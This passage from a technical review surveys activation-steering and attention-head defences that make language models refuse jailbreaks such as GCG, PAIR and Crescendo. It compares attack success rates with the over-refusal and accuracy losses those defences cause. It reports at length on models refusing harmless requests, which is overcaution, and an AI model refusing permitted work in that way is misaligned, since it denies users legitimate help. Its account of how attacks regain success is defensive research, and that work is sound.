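On average, scaling everything works best. But on Llama 3, scaling the neurons as well as the heads undid most of the protection against ADV-LLM gained from scaling the heads, and raised the attack success rate on plain harmful prompts from 0% to 9%. The researchers therefore chose the best combination for each model, so an engineer would have to repeat the comparison for every new model.

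They then ran GCG again to search for suffixes that work against the edited models. With the best combinations, the average ASR was 30% on the new suffixes, compared with about 14% on the old ones. The new suffixes removed more than a third of the apparent protection against GCG. The remaining protection is still substantial, since GCG succeeded 57% of the time against the unedited models.

Safe replies were not always refusals. After the researchers scaled both types of head in Guanaco, Llama Guard judged 30% of the replies to GCG prompts safe, but only 7% contained a typical refusal phrase, even though the list of phrases was broad enough to include "However". Many of the other safe replies may have been off-topic or incoherent. A human annotator also rated the edited models as much safer, but had been instructed to count incoherent replies as safe.

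In a separate comparison on three models, scaling reduced the average ASR under GCG to 2%, compared with 17% for adding a refusal direction to the residual stream. SmoothLLM, which queries the model on several randomly altered copies of each prompt, reached 3% but took about six times as much compute to run. These figures measure only safety, so they don't show which method gives the best trade-off.

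### What the scaling costs

The next table shows the results for the edited models. The ASRs come from the suffixes that GCG found for each version of the model. The ORRs come from 1,000 borderline benign prompts in OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, and accuracy is the average over four benchmarks of knowledge and common sense.

| Model | ASR | ORR, borderline queries | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
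| Llama 3 8B | 23% → 2% | 38.8% → 45.3% | −1.5 points |
| Llama 2 7B | 47% → 13% | 69.4% → 64.2% | −2.8 points |
| Mistral 7B | 64% → 38% | 31.6% → 48.3% | −2.0 points |
| Guanaco 7B | 90% → 82% | 19.7% → 26.2% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70% → 30% | 18.8% → 28.0% | −4.1 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 47% → 17% | 26.1% → 35.9% | −1.6 points |

(Another table in the paper implies an ASR of 11% for the edited Qwen3, but the paper's overall average fits 17%.)

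The paper calls the increases in over-refusal modest and takes them as a sign that scaling sharpens the boundary between harmful and benign queries. That reading is generous, because the ORR rose in five of the six models, by 6.5 to 16.7 points. If 5% of a service's benign queries were as borderline as those tested, the edited Mistral would refuse about 835 more of every 100,000 benign queries. Llama 2's ORR did not rise, but the model still refuses 64% of the borderline queries.

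The paper reports an average accuracy loss of 1.7%, but the average loss calculated from its benchmark scores is about 2.0 points. Some individual losses were larger. Qwen2.5 dropped from 79.2% to 71.6% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. Llama 2's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 11.6 to 18.4.

Raising the scaling factors even slightly above 2 can increase the ASR and reduce accuracy. With 3% of the heads and no neurons, raising both factors from 2 to 4 produced an ASR above 90% under GCG in all six models, which is surprising because incoherent replies usually count as safe. On Qwen3, raising only the detection factor from 2 to 3 lowered the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 70.3% to 43.5% and raised the ASR from 6% to 41%. The limit varies by model. With both factors at 3, the ASR was 14% for Llama 3 and 95% for Llama 2.

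*How to Make LLMs Safer?*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper by Chu, Sun and Weng, presented an earlier version of the method that scaled only the heads. This version, called DRefA (Detection–Refusal Advanced LLM), lowered the ASR on Llama 3 from 23% to 1% under GCG and from 85% to 1% under ADV-LLM. Results in the later paper suggest that reductions this large may come with lower MMLU scores. Two of its heads-only settings brought the ASR under ADV-LLM down to 3% on Llama 3, but they lowered MMLU from 66.6% to 57.3% and 54.9%. The milder standard setting left the ASR at 11% but kept MMLU at 63.3%.

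### Heads that suppress refusal

In some models, weakening the heads that suppress refusal is more useful than strengthening the heads that promote it. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found such suppressing heads in reasoning models. They trained a probe to predict refusal from the last layer's activations and applied it at every token. In poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal rose during the reasoning, stayed high, and then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, which form a fixed template that closes the reasoning. Well-aligned models showed little or no such drop.

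To find the cause of the drop, Yin and colleagues ran the probe separately on each head's output at that point. Most heads had little effect on refusal or promoted it, but a few, mainly in the deeper layers, strongly suppressed it. Setting the factor $\beta_h$ to zero for 3% of the heads brought the ASR below 10%. Before any change, two of the models they studied, both distilled from DeepSeek-R1, answered about 32% of the harmful queries in JailbreakBench.

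The effect on the models' other abilities is unknown, because Yin and colleagues measured general accuracy only for a separate fine-tuning method. They warn that the same activations also serve other tasks, that later parts of a model can compensate for a missing head, and that removing many heads may make the text collapse, so they removed at most 3% of heads when generating replies. An engineer trying this would need to test mathematics and coding in particular, since those are the main reasons to use a reasoning model.

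The probe may have measured harm rather than refusal, because its refusal examples came from harmful prompts and its other examples from ordinary conversations. A later study of six Qwen reasoning models, *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026), supports this reading. Harmfulness remained detectable throughout the reasoning, but strong support for refusal words appeared only where the answer begins. The two studies used different models, so this doesn't rule out a real drop in refusal. The fall in the ASR doesn't depend on what the probe measured.

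### Safety heads as detectors

The activity of selected heads can also be used to detect malicious prompts, without scaling the heads. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built such a detector for vision-language models in *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models*. They trained a separate probe on each head's output just before the first word of the reply. With 10% of the data for training, more than half of the heads separated malicious prompts from benign ones with over 80% accuracy. With only one or two training examples, few heads still did, and Zheng and colleagues call these the safety heads.

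A simple linear classifier was trained on the outputs of the safety heads, joined into one long vector. If the classifier flags a prompt, the software adds a warning to the prompt and lets the model reply as usual, so the model can still answer if the flag was a false alarm.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B on MM-SafetyBench | ASR | ORR |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.2% | 5.1% |
| AdaShield, a defence that adds a safety prompt | 14.8% | 33.2% |
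| Safety-head detector | 3.6% | 10.0% |

The model's MM-Vet score barely changed, from 31.7 to 32.2. The method changes the model's computation only on prompts that the detector flags, so the score could only fall if the detector wrongly flagged a harmless prompt.

MM-SafetyBench makes detection look easier than it is, however. Its malicious and benign prompts differ only in their images, and a classifier that used only the image encoder reached 94% accuracy, compared with 95% for the safety heads. On VLGuard, where the harm can also lie in the text, the image encoder did no better than chance, while a detector trained on safety heads reached 98%. A detector trained on MM-SafetyBench was 88.6% accurate on VLGuard without further training, which is a better guide to how it would handle an unfamiliar attack.

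### How concentrated refusal is

Scaling 3% of the heads makes sense only if those heads matter much more than the rest. Two papers found that disabling a small number of heads can greatly weaken refusal: *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) and *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). But in *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026), disabling up to 20 top-ranked heads changed at most one refusal in each of three models.

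Huang and colleagues found the important heads mostly in the middle and upper layers, and they note that Zhou and colleagues had placed them mainly in the early ones. The choice of ranking may explain part of this disagreement. Detection heads tend to come earlier than refusal heads, so the two groups may have identified different parts of the same process. Zhou and colleagues also report that models fine-tuned from the same base share safety heads, so a developer with several related models could do less profiling.

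If refusal depends on only a few heads, a jailbreak that keeps those heads inactive also weakens the defence. Doubling a contribution of 3 adds 3, but only 0.5 if an attack has already cut the contribution to 0.5. Huang and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts reduced the combined contribution of the eight highest-scoring heads in Llama 2. This may be one reason GCG regained some of its success when it searched against the edited models.

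Attention heads are also only part of what produces refusals. Weng and colleagues compared 18 models of 1 to 27 billion parameters before and after the training that makes them assistants. Attention carried more of the information that a query was harmful than the feed-forward blocks did, especially in the early layers. But in all 18 trained models, the feed-forward blocks did more than attention to raise the probability of refusal words on harmful queries, mostly near the end of the network. This measure takes word probabilities from every layer, which may favour the late ones. However, when Weng and colleagues altered attention and then reset the later feed-forward blocks to their original outputs, much of the effect on refusal disappeared.

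Scaling heads may therefore achieve little if the feed-forward blocks do not turn the stronger signal into a refusal. This seems to happen in Qwen2.5. Under the GCG attack, scaling both types of head lowered its attack success rate from 73% to 44%, while scaling only the safety neurons lowered it to 12%.

A developer who can retrain the model can also spread refusal over more heads. Huang and colleagues did this by switching off a random half of the heads at each training step on harmful instructions, so the model had to learn to refuse without relying on any particular heads. Across four models and four attacks, the share of harmful replies fell from 38–100% to 0–21%. Over-refusal on difficult borderline queries rose or fell by less than 2.5 points. Some of the gain may come from the extra training on refusals rather than from switching off heads.

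## Adding a refusal direction to the residual stream

Instead of scaling what attention heads compute, an engineer can add a refusal direction $r$, usually a difference in means, to the residual stream. The operation is

$$x_i^{(l)} \leftarrow x_i^{(l)} + \alpha r$$

at a layer $l$ and at every token position $i$, both in the prompt and in the reply as the model writes it. The steering strength $\alpha$ is the same for every query.

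### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream has only two entries and the model refuses whenever the first is above 3. The second entry holds something unrelated, such as how formal the reply will be. The refusal direction is (4, 1). Its second entry isn't zero because the harmful queries used in profiling happened to be a little more formal than the benign ones.

| Query | No steering | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
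|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken request for a weapon | (2, 1), answered | (4, 1.5), refused | (6, 2), refused |
| Question about grammar | (0, 2), answered | (2, 2.5), answered | (4, 3), refused |
| How to kill a Linux process | (2.5, 2), answered | (4.5, 2.5), refused | (6.5, 3), refused |

The jailbroken request crosses the refusal boundary at a strength of 0.25 and the grammar question at 0.75, so at any strength between these the model refuses the first and answers the second. No strength makes it refuse the jailbroken request but answer the Linux question, because the Linux question starts closer to the boundary and adding the direction moves every query by the same amount. Adding the direction also makes the answer to the grammar question more formal, even at a strength too low to cause a refusal.

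More generally, if the model refuses when $w \cdot x > b$, then steering changes the test to

$$w \cdot x > b - \alpha\, (w \cdot r)$$

In this simplified picture, adding the refusal direction only lowers the threshold for refusing, so the model becomes more cautious but no better at telling harmful queries from benign ones. Real models have many non-linear layers after the addition, so the ranking of queries can change somewhat, and the size of that change has to be measured.

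### Why harmless requests get refused

Arditi and colleagues tested whether the direction alone is enough to cause refusal. They added the full difference in means, at the layer it came from, while 13 chat models processed 100 harmless Alpaca instructions, and this made the models refuse. Cheng and colleagues later repeated the test on three other models. With the vector added, Gemma 2 2B answered none of 100 harmless prompts, Llama 3.2 3B answered three and Qwen 3 8B answered two, for ORRs of 97% to 100%.

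Refusing benign queries is a failure for a defence. It happens because the added vector doesn't depend on the query, so the model gets the same push toward refusal whether the user asks about yoga or explosives. Lowering the strength spares the benign queries that start far from the refusal boundary, but it doesn't make the addition more selective.

### Choosing the layer and the strength

Researchers usually choose the layer and strength by grid search. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* tries combinations of the two on a validation set and applies the best one to the test set. Testing six layers and five strengths on 400 validation queries would require 12,000 replies. Theory so far offers little help with the choice, and *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), which tries to develop such a theory, describes current practice as ad hoc tuning.

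In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) steered layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, layer 16 of Llama 3 8B and layer 14 of Qwen 7B, all near the middle of the network. They sensibly used the smallest steering strength that made the model refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts while keeping over-refusal under a chosen limit.

Steering strengths from different models aren't comparable, most likely because activations are much longer vectors in some models than in others. Joad and colleagues first scale each direction to a length of one, and their main results use a strength of 100 for Gemma, 2.5 for Llama and 15 for Qwen. An engineer could avoid the confusion by stating the strength as a fraction of the average activation's length.

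The choice of token positions seems to matter less. In a related experiment, Joad and colleagues steered the prompt, the reply or both, at every token or at every second or third token. Steering more often or at a deeper layer needed less strength for the same effect, but the trade-off between refusal and over-refusal kept the same shape. More profiling data is also unlikely to help much. Directions computed from 32 harmful and 32 benign prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with one computed from nearly 20,000 prompts.

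### What happens as the strength rises

The sweep by Joad and colleagues used 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. The unsteered model had refused half of each set, so the benign prompts are far harder than ordinary traffic. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B with a direction computed from general safety refusals:

| Strength | Harmful prompts refused | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 25% |
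| 30 | 97% | 59% |
| 60 | 100% | 99% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

Raising the strength from 10 to 30 stops two more harmful prompts and costs 34 benign ones. At 60, the model refuses practically everything.

The table has no row for zero steering strength because the starting rates are unclear. The test set was built so that both rates should start at 50%, but then a little steering toward refusal would have halved over-refusal, which is hard to believe. For Llama 3, the paper does report rates at zero strength, and they are 44% and 26%, not 50%. Some of the benign prompts probably counted as refused when the researchers built the test set and as answered when they measured again. The differences between strengths are more trustworthy than any comparison with the unsteered model.

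Steering too strongly can make a model refuse less often. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports tests of a related kind of steering at a range of strengths on two small Qwen3 models. Refusals of unsafe requests peaked at strengths of about 0.3 to 0.5, reaching 90 to 95% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 40 to 77% for the 1.7-billion-parameter one. At higher strengths they fell almost to zero, probably because the steering had disrupted the model too much for it to write a coherent refusal. The larger model also refused up to about 52% of XSTest's safe prompts.

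A falling ORR at high strength can therefore mean that the model is producing garbage, which is worse than refusing. A sweep should report the share of degenerate replies next to the refusal rates. *Genesis Steering* (2026) does this and rules out any strength at which more than 10% of replies degenerate. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) defines a degenerate reply in terms a program can check: fewer than five tokens, a token repeated more than 15 times in a row, or a perplexity above about 148 under the unsteered model. It removes these replies from its data, but a test of a defence should count them as failures, because users would still receive them.

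The protection also depends on the attack. *BarrierSteer* (2026), which proposes a rival method, tests activation addition as a baseline on Qwen2-1.5B. Addition lowered the ASR from 17.5% to 6.25% on direct requests and from 27.5% to 7.5% on AutoDAN, an automated attack that writes readable jailbreaks. On AutoPrompt, which searches for effective strings of tokens, the ASR fell only from 30% to 27.5%. A safety reminder in the prompt worked better against AutoPrompt (3.75% ASR) than against AutoDAN (33.75%). According to *AlphaSteer* (2025), which proposes another rival method, older steering methods keep the model useful only at low strengths, and the model becomes less useful as the DSR rises.

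### Whether another direction would do better

If a refusal direction makes a model refuse too many harmless requests, an engineer might look for a better one. Joad and colleagues computed 11 directions from refusals of different kinds of requests, including hate speech, unqualified professional advice, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a person. The directions differed, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly unrelated.

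The directions nevertheless led to much the same trade-off. On Gemma at a strength of 30, the ORR ranged from 38% to 82%, but mostly because some directions take effect at lower strengths than others. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person needed a strength of 60 to reach an ORR of 66%, and the model then refused all the harmful prompts. The direction for help with crimes reached the same ORR at a strength of 30, and the model refused 98% of them. The paper's main table is less informative because it compares the directions at strengths where nearly all of them make the model refuse almost everything.

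The choice of direction did affect the wording of refusals. When steered along the direction for incomplete questions, Gemma mostly replied that it didn't understand, even if the request was plainly harmful. When steered along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, it always said it was unable to do what was asked. The pattern was weaker in Llama and Qwen. A developer could use this to get a more appropriate style of refusal, but users who are told that a clear question makes no sense may be more annoyed than if they had received an ordinary refusal.

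Other work also finds more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues in which families of directions, forming cones, could control refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* finds that even five directions together did not fully capture refusal outside safety contexts. These results complicate the claim that a single direction mediates refusal, but they don't show that adding a fixed amount along several directions would avoid refusals of benign queries.

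### How the added vector produces a refusal

Cheng and colleagues traced the effect of the vector by running each model with and without steering. For every token of the reply, they copied selected quantities from the unsteered run into the steered one and checked whether the model still refused. If refusal disappears when one quantity stays at its unsteered value, steering must have worked partly through that quantity. They also subtracted the steering vector from the inputs of particular components. The table shows how many harmless prompts each model answered, so a low number means steering still worked.

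| Part of the effect removed | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| Changes in attention weights | 3% | 14% | 7% |
| Changes in value vectors | 57% | 99% | 49% |
| The vector's direct effect on values | 35% | 89% | 19% |
| The vector's direct effect on feed-forward blocks | 29% | 53% | 62% |

These figures are the basis for the earlier finding that steering works mainly through what attention heads copy. In Qwen, though, the feed-forward blocks matter at least as much. The losses overlap, so they don't sum to the total effect.

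The attention formula helps explain why the weights matter so little. Adding $\alpha r$ to every token adds roughly $\alpha W_V r$ to every value vector, where $W_V$ is the head's value matrix. The weights sum to one, so the head's output becomes

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,(v_j + \alpha W_V r) = o_i + \alpha W_V r$$

The extra term is the same wherever the head attends, ignoring normalisation, a rescaling step before each layer that changes the term's size from token to token. The term also contains no information about the query, which is another way to see why unconditional steering over-refuses. Cheng and colleagues compared these extra terms with the model's vocabulary and found that one head in Gemma consistently promoted words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding".

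About 10% of the connections between components were enough to recover 85% of the steering effect. Cheng and colleagues also trained two other kinds of refusal vector for the smaller models. These vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 with each other and with the difference in means, but they used roughly 90% or more of the same connections. This may explain why the 11 directions in the sweep gave such similar trade-offs, though those directions came from different kinds of refusal rather than different training methods.

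The vector kept most of its effect when 85 to 96% of its entries were set to zero. A sparser vector might disturb fewer unrelated computations, but it would still be a poor defence if it made the model refuse harmless requests. The study covers only refusal, and only the best layer in each of three fairly small models.

### Steering with sparse-autoencoder features

A more precise direction might cause less damage. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to express each of a model's activation vectors as a combination of a few directions from a long list. Researchers call these directions features, and many seem to correspond to a recognisable topic or behaviour. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on layer 6 of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. On any one token,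 32 of the features were active.

They steered by clamping, which means holding a feature's activation $z_k$ at a constant $c$. Once the software adds back what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, this is equivalent to

$$x \leftarrow x + (c - z_k)\, d_k$$

where $d_k$ is the feature's direction. Clamping is thus ordinary addition with a strength that shrinks when the feature is already active. If a refusal feature is inactive on harmless queries, they get the largest push.

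To find refusal features, O'Brien and colleagues asked the model for a manual on making Molotov cocktails. They took the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal and clamped each to 12 on a sample of 250 prompts. Feature 22373 made the model refuse 97% of harmful prompts and 65% of benign ones. For feature 20528, the rates were 84% and 18%. They chose 22373 for the main experiments because it made the model refuse more harmful prompts, although 20528 separates harmful prompts from benign ones much better.

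The table shows the results on the full WildGuard test set, which includes jailbreaks, and on two benchmarks unrelated to refusal, MMLU and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

| Phi-3 Mini | Harmful refused | ORR | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Safety instruction only | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| PASTA on the safety instruction | 91.6% | 56.4% | 56.3% | 69.1% |
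| Feature 20528 at 12 | 79.1% | 19.5% | 57.5% | 76.9% |
| Feature 22373 at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature 22373 at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The benchmark losses are the most important result. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the steered model's benchmark answers, so the model had become worse at answering the questions. Its scores fell in every broad area of MMLU, including mathematics, and it picked answer C far more often than the others. At the strongest setting in the table, it scored only 11 points above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

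Forcing any single feature to a high value seems to disrupt the model, so the loss of accuracy may not be specific to refusal. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped a feature for Western philosophy as a control, accuracy sometimes fell further than with the refusal feature, and the model once claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The trade-off was similar in Llama 3.1 8B, where a clamp of 2.5 raised refusals of harmful prompts from 59.8% to 80.0% but lowered GSM8K accuracy from 78.9% to 60.7%. Joad and colleagues averaged the directions of ten features instead of clamping one, and also found that refusal and over-refusal rose together.

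The PASTA row reports a rare direct test of attention steering for refusal. The researchers used a toxicity task to choose 64 attention heads, then steered them toward the safety instruction. Compared with the instruction alone, this raised refusals of harmful prompts by 22 points and over-refusal by 38. It also failed against Crescendo, an attack in which another model leads up to the harmful request over as many as ten turns. The average attack success rate was 56% without a defence, 29% with the instruction alone and 68% with PASTA. The test covered only one small model and one way of choosing the heads, so it doesn't rule out attention steering, but the result is discouraging for PASTA.

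Milder clamps worked well against GCG suffixes. Clamping both refusal features to 5 lowered the ASR from 53.8% to 8.0%, while MMLU fell by 4.6 points and GSM8K rose slightly. However, the attacker had searched for these suffixes on the unsteered model, and the test did not measure over-refusal. Against PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary language, clamping feature 22373 to 6 only reduced the ASR from 91% to 82%. Clamping it to 12 reduced the ASR to 10%, but that setting ruined the benchmark scores.

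### SafeSteer: safe answers instead of refusals

*SafeSteer* (Ghosh, Ziser and colleagues, 2025) aims to make the model give a harmless answer that stays on the topic of a harmful query, instead of refusing. One example is a character in a crime game, who can't keep interrupting the story to refuse but still shouldn't give real criminal advice.

The method computes a separate vector for each category of harm, such as hate speech or physical harm. Each vector is the average activation on safe text minus the average on unsafe text in that category, so adding it moves the model away from harm. An optional filter keeps only the longest half of the individual differences. The software adds the vector to the attention activations of one layer, typically layer 14 of 32, and the vector passes from there into the residual stream. When asked for the easiest way to win a fight, the unsteered model first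 suggested killing the opponent, while the steered model recommended fighting fairly and controlling one's emotions.

With Alpaca as the source of safe text, steering Llama 3 8B cut the share of unsafe replies from 80–92.5% to zero in all three categories tested. Helpfulness, scored from 0 to 4 by a reward model that predicts human ratings, rose by 0.13 and 0.21 in two categories and fell by 0.30 in the third. The gains mean little because the paper reports the unsteered model's helpfulness in one category as 0.54 in one table and 0.87 in another.

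Safe text on matched topics gave worse results, although matching should isolate the harm. Unsafe replies again fell to zero, but coherence dropped from 2.5–3.0 to 1.4–2.0. Some of those replies may have been safe only because they made little sense. The paper also reports results from the best layer for each case, which makes the method look better than it is.

The best evidence on quality comes from Llama 2 7B Chat, where steered replies scored 3.0 to 3.5 for helpfulness, close to the unsteered model's 3.1 to 3.3. Contrastive activation addition, an older method that takes its vector from multiple-choice questions, scored about 1.9. The comparison shows that gentle steering can preserve quality, but it doesn't show that steering makes the model much safer, because the unsteered model was already fairly safe.

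Ghosh and colleagues say that SafeSteer isn't good enough to be the only safety filter. Its test prompts all came from categories of harm, so the results don't show how it affects benign queries. The experiments also gave SafeSteer the right category for each prompt. The developer of a crime game can set the categories in advance, but the operator of a general assistant would first have to work out which category, if any, each query belongs to.

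## Restricting steering to harmful queries

To reduce the over-refusal that a fixed refusal vector causes, researchers have since 2024 proposed several ways to make the push depend on the query. Most of them replace the fixed addition with

$$x \leftarrow x + s(x)\, r$$

where $s(x)$ is a strength that the software computes from the model's own activations. It should be large on harmful queries and close to zero on benign ones. How well this works depends on what $s(x)$ measures, and on how it behaves for benign queries unlike those used to set it up.

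A separate measure of harm could distinguish the jailbroken request for a weapon from the question about killing a Linux process, which no fixed steering strength could do in the earlier example. Evidence that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately suggests that such a measure is often available.

### Switching steering on and off

The simplest form of $s(x)$ is a gate that applies either the whole vector or nothing. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a gated method called CAST. It relies on a second vector, the condition vector $c$, which represents a class of queries such as harmful ones. CAST steers a query when

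$$\frac{|x \cdot c|}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert} > \theta$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold. Lee and colleagues define the left side as the cosine similarity between the activation and its own projection onto $c$, which reduces to this expression. With $c = (1, 0)$ and an activation of (3, 4), the projection is (3, 0) and the similarity is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore switch steering on.

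An activation of (−3, 4) also scores 0.6, because the formula drops the sign. A query whose activation points away from the condition vector can therefore trigger steering as easily as one whose activation points toward it. In some layers, harmful queries score lower than harmless ones, so CAST steers when the score is below the threshold instead of above it.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Combine 100 everyday instructions from Alpaca with 100 typical openings of refusals and of compliant replies, which gives 10,000 contrasting pairs. The refusal vector is the first principal component of the activations on those openings, the direction along which they vary most.
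2. Write 4,050 harmful prompts with a language model, 90 for each of 45 categories of harm, and pair each with a random Alpaca instruction. The condition vector is the first principal component of these activations, averaged over all the tokens of each prompt.
3. Search for the layer, threshold and direction of comparison that best separate the two sets. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which reimplements CAST, searches the first 15 layers and takes the setting with the highest F1, a score that combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct.
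4. Choose the layers and strength for the refusal vector by hand.
5. Check the condition while the model reads the prompt. If it holds, add the refusal vector throughout the reply.

Most of the experiments take less than an hour to reproduce, and the search takes up most of that time. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for the side effects of steering, tests CAST with the same refusal vector and strength as ungated steering, so any difference in their results comes from CAST's gate.

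The gate can also enforce rules that have little to do with harm. The operator of a legal assistant could make it refuse everything except questions about legal advice. An operator could combine several condition vectors, such as one for adult content and one for social stereotypes, so that a match with any of them triggers a refusal.

According to jeybird248's *Literature Review*, an online review of the CAST paper, CAST made a model refuse 90.7% of harmful prompts and 2.2% of harmless ones. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, as did the harmless examples used to build the condition vector, so this is weak evidence about how often CAST refuses other kinds of harmless queries.

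The gate's most visible failure is its false alarms on mathematics. *AlphaSteer* reports a comparison in which models with CAST solved none of the mathematics problems. The condition vector contrasts harmful prompts with everyday instructions, and mathematics problems don't closely resemble either. The threshold search probably includes few of these problems, so it can easily choose a threshold that they exceed. Adding them to the benign examples might fix this failure, but it wouldn't prevent false alarms on other unfamiliar kinds of query. False alarms are also damaging because the gate then applies the full refusal vector to the query.

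A gate can also be too strict. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) describes this problem in tests of CAST for reducing toxic language. When the gate rarely fires, raising the steering strength hardly helps, because CAST doesn't steer most of the relevant prompts. On Gemma 2 2B, CAST preserved other abilities but barely reduced toxicity. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, it lowered both MMLU accuracy and fluency. The gate worked better on the 7B version of Qwen, and the paper suggests that larger models give the gate more information.

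### Reversing the push on benign queries

At best, CAST leaves the model's behavior on benign queries unchanged, so it doesn't correct refusals that the unsteered model already makes. In *SCANS*, Cao, Yang and Zhao (2025) try to correct those refusals too. They set $s(x)$ to $+\alpha$ for queries that look harmful and $-\alpha$ for queries that look benign, which steers the model away from refusing the latter.

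SCANS chooses the sign of the steering vector by appending a compliant opening such as "Sure" to the query and measuring how the last-token activation changes between the end of the query and the end of the opening. The model was trained to refuse harmful requests, so the change should differ between harmful and benign queries. Cao and colleagues average the change over 64 harmful queries, then use cosine similarity to compare each new query's change with that average. If the similarity, averaged over several layers, falls below a threshold $T$, SCANS treats the query as benign.

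The method steers the middle third of the layers, where the refusal vectors promote words such as "cannot" and "rejected". Steering the early layers of Llama 2 7B instead of the middle ones raised its perplexity from about 8 to nearly 3,000.

The table shows each model with and without SCANS. XSTest contains safe and unsafe prompts, and OKTest contains 300 safe questions with alarming words.

| Model | ORR, XSTest | ORR, OKTest | ASR, XSTest | MMLU |
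|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.0% → 9.2% | 53.7% → 0.3% | 0.0% → 6.5% | 47.2% → 40.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 34.4% → 7.2% | 20.3% → 0.3% | 0.5% → 2.5% | 53.6% → 53.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 20.8% → 5.6% | 19.0% → 3.0% | 12.0% → 13.0% | 49.9% → 46.8% |
| Vicuna 13B | 16.8% → 9.2% | 19.3% → 3.3% | 2.0% → 6.5% | 55.8% → 55.0% |
| Average | 32.5% → 7.8% | 28.1% → 1.7% | 3.6% → 7.1% | 51.6% → 48.8% |

Cao and colleagues report that SCANS reduces false refusals by 24.7% on XSTest and 26.3% on OKTest. The averages in the table show that these are percentage points. The relative reductions are about 76% and 94%.

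SCANS steers every query, which probably explains the loss of accuracy. It steers a multiple-choice question in MMLU as strongly as a harmful query, but in the opposite direction. Llama 2 7B lost 6.7 points, which is a lot for a method meant to make the model more helpful. The two 13B models lost less than a point each.

The sign rule also makes one kind of error worse than having no defence. If an attack looks benign to the classifier, SCANS pushes the model to comply with it. On Llama 2 7B, the balance depends on a narrow range of thresholds:

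| Threshold | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Unsafe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 33.2% | 99.5% |
| 0.75 | 9.2% | 93.5% |
| 0.80 | 3.6% | 71.0% |

The unsteered model refused every unsafe prompt. Cao and colleagues cite this comparison as their reason for choosing a threshold of 0.75. They therefore set the threshold on the same benchmark they report, so the main results are probably somewhat optimistic. Their harmful queries were also plain requests rather than jailbreaks, so the evidence supports using SCANS to correct an overcautious model, but not to defend against attacks.

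### Varying the strength

A gate treats a query just above the threshold like one far above it. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, vary the strength continuously instead. They start from three groups of queries: harmful ones that the unsteered model refuses, harmful ones that it answers, and benign ones that it answers. Two subtractions of average activations give the directions:

- Rejection direction $d_R$ = refused harmful − answered harmful
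- Harmfulness direction $d_H$ = answered benign − answered harmful

Despite its name, the harmfulness direction points toward harmless queries. With $\mu$ for the average of the answered harmful queries, each new query gets a position along each direction, and each position sets a strength:

$$p_R = (x - \mu)\cdot d_R, \quad \lambda_r = w_r\, p_R + b_r \qquad\qquad p_H = (x - \mu)\cdot d_H, \quad \lambda_c = w_c\, p_H + b_c$$

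To fit the first line, Zhao and colleagues took harmful queries that the model answered and recorded how much steering each needed before the model refused. Queries further from refusal needed more steering. To fit the second line, they took benign queries that the model wrongly refused and recorded how much steering toward compliance each needed. They then adjusted both fits with a small search on validation data, which included some jailbreaks.

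The software adds $\lambda_r d_R + \lambda_c v$ at every layer and token, where $v$ is the projection of $d_H$ onto $d_R$. Both terms are therefore parallel to $d_R$, so the harmfulness direction $d_H$ only affects how far the activation moves toward or away from refusal.

Suppose $\lambda_r = 0.1 - 0.05\,p_R$, $\lambda_c = 0.06\,p_H$, and $v = -d_R$. The net push toward refusal is then $\lambda_r - \lambda_c$.

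| Query (invented) | $p_R$ | $p_H$ | $\lambda_r$ | $\lambda_c$ | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | −4 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Benign, like the profiling data | −4 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Benign, unfamiliar | −4 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

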